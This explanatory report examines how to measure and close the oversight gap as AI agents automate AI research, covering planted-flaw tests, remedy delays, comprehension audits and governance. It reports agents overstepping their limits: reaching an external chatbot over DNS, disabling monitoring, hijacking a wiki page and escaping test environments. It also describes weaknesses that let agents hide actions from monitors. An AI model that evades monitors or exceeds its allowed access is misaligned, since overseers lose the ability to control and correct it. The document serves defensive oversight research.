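*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen without anyone becoming careless. At the software company that set out to double its output, reviewers paid about as much attention as before, but agents gave them far more code to review. The gap can also shrink, because agents leave detailed logs, companies can watch them constantly in a way that human staff would not accept, and better agents may make fewer mistakes.

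Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of automation and its effects. For the one that comes closest to measuring the gap, a company takes a random sample of its agents' finished work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and records who reviewed each item, how closely, which defects came to light and when. Suppose serious defects turn up in 1% of the changes that people reviewed closely and in 4% of those that only an AI system reviewed. The company would then have some reason to think it had handed over too much. But if people had chosen to review the riskiest changes themselves, the two rates might be equal even though human review was helping a great deal. The metric also leaves out defects that nobody finds.

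Two other metrics are much more useful together than apart. One counts incidents in which agents tried to subvert real research, for example by manipulating an evaluation. For the other, the company instructs an AI system to attempt similar subversion in a copy of its research environment and measures how many attempts its oversight catches.

Recorded incidents can fall while actual incidents rise. Suppose a company records 30 incidents in spring and 20 in summer, but its oversight caught 60% of staged attempts at misbehavior in spring and only 20% in summer. The real number of incidents probably rose from about 50 to about 100. This estimate assumes that oversight catches real and staged attempts at the same rate, but a model may misbehave less subtly when instructed to than when it does so unprompted.

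### Planted flaws and slow repairs

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to run a similar test on the whole chain of review, including the people at the end of it. The company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, throughout its agents' real work and measure the share that neither monitors nor people catch. Other fields already do this. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of fake weapons to airport staff's X-ray screens to see how many they miss, and American clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator already knows.

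A company that plants flaws to test its oversight would do better to count a flaw as caught only if somebody acted on it. At Anthropic, a planted flaw would have to trip a monitor and then get through the AI filters before a person read about it. If a filter discarded a flaw that the monitor had flagged, one could argue that the monitor caught it, although no person ever heard of it. Even the stricter count would probably make oversight look better than it is, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues note.

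Their second measure is the time from an agent's action to the remedy. It is the total time taken for a monitor to flag the action, for a person to look at the flag, and for that person and their colleagues to fix the problem. In September 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach an external chatbot. A person was looking at the run within about 18 minutes, but OpenAI took another 2.5 hours to stop it.

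Nearly 90% of the delay came after a person had started looking, so a perfect monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes. Giving the first reviewer the authority to stop the run, if they lacked it, would have helped much more. An agent writing as fast as those that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem would have produced about 370,000 tokens in those 2.5 hours.

The delay could become much longer in a serious incident. If agents set off 5,000 flags that people had to read, and people read 50 a week, as they do at Anthropic, the review would take almost two years. People would surely work faster in an emergency, and many of the flags would probably concern the same thing. Still, Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a sudden increase in the delay as an alarm.

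A company can make the number look better without making anything safer. It could set its monitor to flag only the most obvious cases, which people can deal with quickly. It could also let AI agents stop other agents' runs, which might well be sensible but would hand more of the oversight to AI. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report separately on the flags that agents resolve without people.

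### Decisions that stay with people

Catching faults would help less if agents could decide what to do about them. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want each company to publish a list of decisions it will not delegate to agents, however capable they become. The list could include approving large training runs, deploying a model inside the company, choosing which version of a model to develop further, and weakening oversight of agents. Epoch AI's catalogue of AI R&D tasks includes several research decisions of this kind, but not safety decisions such as whether to relax monitoring.

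Chan and colleagues propose a related list of what agents may do without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. Companies must already make most of these choices when they give agents access to their systems, so writing them down should take little extra work. But the list might not match practice, because staff may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

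Whenever somebody signs off a major decision, a company could ask whether an AI system generated the options, whether it drafted the memo, and whether people adopted its recommendation without significant changes. Staff might play down the role of AI to protect their reputations, so the answers would be more convincing alongside a test with deliberately flawed proposals. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to disclose every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people. If OpenAI had reserved the decision to weaken oversight, these disclosures would presumably have included the agents that launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

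A list of decisions reserved for people could still leave agents with a lot of freedom. An agent that isn't allowed to start a large training run might run thousands of small experiments and so determine which large run people consider. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring how much compute agents can use at their own discretion, because that amount limits how far they can pursue a direction nobody has approved.

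### An oral exam for researchers

Most of these metrics have no obvious danger level. For example, it is unclear whether a company should stop if agents write the first draft of 60% of its major decisions. Bodkin and colleagues try to avoid this problem with comprehension audits, in which the company has to halt a part of its work if the people responsible for that part cannot explain it.

Independent auditors would work inside the company for months and follow its code, experiments and planned releases. They would choose some pieces of work at random, and others because they were important or showed signs that nobody had looked closely. One piece of work might involve hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed it and accepted the results would have to answer for all of it.

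For example, a researcher might ask an agent whether a model learns better from data without duplicate documents. The auditors first study the code and the results without telling the researcher. If they decide to go ahead, they call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. The researcher may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or answer questions. The auditors might ask how similar two documents had to be to count as duplicates, who chose that limit, and what kinds of text the filter removed.

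A researcher who had read only the final comparison could not answer the auditors. Looking up the answer the night before would not count either, because the auditors want to know what people understood when they accepted the work. Somebody on the team must be able to explain in depth the design, the code and how the research proceeded, but good familiarity with the findings and their analysis is enough. Nobody has to explain why the finished model behaves as it does beyond what the field generally understands.

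The team passes, passes on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fails. One critical gap means the team fails. The company must then hold back every release that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the auditors have verified that people understand it. A unit that fails repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. A team can appeal, but the halt stays in force during the appeal. Bodkin and colleagues want no penalties for individuals, so that people have less reason to bluff.

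A company would not need many random audits to discover a general loss of understanding. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. That chance falls to 58% if one piece in 20 would fail, and to 16% if one in 100 would. Random audits are therefore a good way to find out that people have stopped understanding what their agents do, but they are unlikely to catch the one badly understood change that does lasting damage, so auditors would need other clues to find it.

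Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. This is very little time for a leading AI company. But the estimate leaves out the much longer time staff would need to understand work they would otherwise accept unread. Once fast agents do the rest of the research, even a little human work slows it considerably. Supporters of the audits can reasonably answer that oversight requires this delay, but companies might not want to accept it.

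Nobody has yet tried such an audit at a leading AI company. The paper's two worked examples are fictional, and a Claude model drafted them. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if a pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell from the result whether the staff understood their work or the auditors were unable to detect the gaps. Few outsiders know enough about frontier AI to conduct an audit, and those who do may depend on the companies for income or access.

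People can also understand their work and still be wrong. A team might correctly explain how it assembled its training data without noticing a bias that an agent had put there. The audits would make such faults easier to notice, since somebody would know how the data should look, but they would not replace an overall safety assessment of the finished model.

### Four safeguards, a year and a half later

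*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, April 2025) set out four safeguards before agents did much of this work. The safeguards came from a workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. The paper recommends that companies have the first two in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. It defines this point as when losing its agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. OpenAI's researchers have said they would give up 40% of their team to keep their agents, so at least one company seems close to that point.

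The first safeguard is that developers thoroughly understand how they train and test their AI systems and why they think the systems are safe. Clymer and colleagues add that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess the safety evidence unless they have compelling reasons to trust them. Companies have visibly moved away from this safeguard, since AI systems now filter and summarise much of that evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much work their agents do, but Bodkin and colleagues found no leading company that publishes any measure of how well its people understand the results.

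Companies have made more progress on the second safeguard, detecting agents that use large amounts of compute for unauthorised purposes. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would use significantly more compute to monitor its models' chains of thought. But METR and Redwood Research then reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

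The other two safeguards concern a later stage, when agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues accept that agents may never reach this stage. By that stage, companies should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks from their accelerated research, including risks from unreleased models.

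OpenAI's recent record on disclosure is not very encouraging. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, while the company was dealing with the Hugging Face attack, it did not disclose that agents had turned a wiki page into a message board. The incident was far from a catastrophe. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and is working on rules for disclosing such incidents.

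Finally, neither well-funded attackers nor the AI systems themselves should be able to steal the most important software, including a model's weights. OpenAI has tightened access to its weights and built more isolated test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that when OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences, they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape those environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out a route that would take more effort. Clymer and colleagues thought most safety practices would need more than two years of preparation, and less time than that has passed so far.

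### Who has to do what

These safeguards do not bind anybody, and nor do most of the steps that companies and governments have taken since:

| Step | Does it bind anyone? | Does it cover AI used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | No, OpenAI decided when to start and stop | Yes |
| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to embed evaluators | No | Yes, evaluators would get access like an employee's |
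| White House accord | No | Possibly, through the promised internal controls |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes, large developers | Yes, but they describe their own approach |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No specific duty to report on Handoff |
| Federal bills on emergency powers | Not yet law | Possibly, in an emergency |

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026, apparently after the incident with the external chatbot. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. Although the pause gave the company time to find and repair serious weaknesses, no outsider had to agree that the repairs were good enough.

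Embedded evaluators could make the next such decision easier to check. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to require it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither promise includes testing what the staff understand, though the evaluators would be well placed to do it. Under a voluntary pledge, the company can also still decide what the evaluators may publish, as METR found at Anthropic.

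The White House accord addresses similar issues. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that leading technology companies had signed it, and that it involves internal controls and an external auditor. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment but not a penalty.

California's law is stronger. As Chan and colleagues explain, it requires each large developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. This matters because an agent that helps build its successor may never be released to the public, so rules that apply only at release would miss it. But the law makes developers describe their approach without requiring them to meet a standard, which is a much weaker duty. A company could presumably comply by explaining that AI systems do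 nearly all of its checking.

New York and Illinois have also passed safety laws. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed rules mostly don't require specific information about Handoff. They think companies could add it to the reports that California and New York already require, and they want a federal standards body to draw up common measures. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report how far they have automated their R&D. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would give federal officials emergency powers over AI, but officials would still need to know that something was wrong before they could use those powers.

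### Secrets and rivals

Companies have good reasons to keep some of these details private. Chan and colleagues consider information about AI's role in major decisions highly sensitive because it could reveal a company's strategy. A list of what agents may do without approval could show attackers where to look. Publishing how a company plants flaws could also undermine safety, because a future model might read the account and learn to recognise the flaws.

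Confidential reports to a government would avoid most of this. Chan and colleagues also suggest publishing averages for the whole industry, but an average can hide the company that people most need to know about. If five companies miss 10% of planted flaws and a sixth misses 60%, the average is about 18%.

The people who receive the reports also need to be able to trust them. A company might understate how much work it has automated if it expects a high figure to attract regulators' attention, so Chan and colleagues want independent organisations to check the figures or collect some of the data themselves. Even honest companies may define a "defect" or a "human review" so differently that nobody can compare their figures.

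Competition is harder to deal with. A company that fears falling behind while a release is on hold may want gentler auditors or easier questions. Bodkin and colleagues therefore prefer rules that apply to every leading developer, with auditors whom the companies do not choose. Such rules would help within one country, but developers elsewhere could carry on. OpenAI's pause suggests that a leading company will accept a stop of 11 days. It might be much less willing to stop for the months its staff could need to understand what their agents have built, especially if its rivals did not have to.
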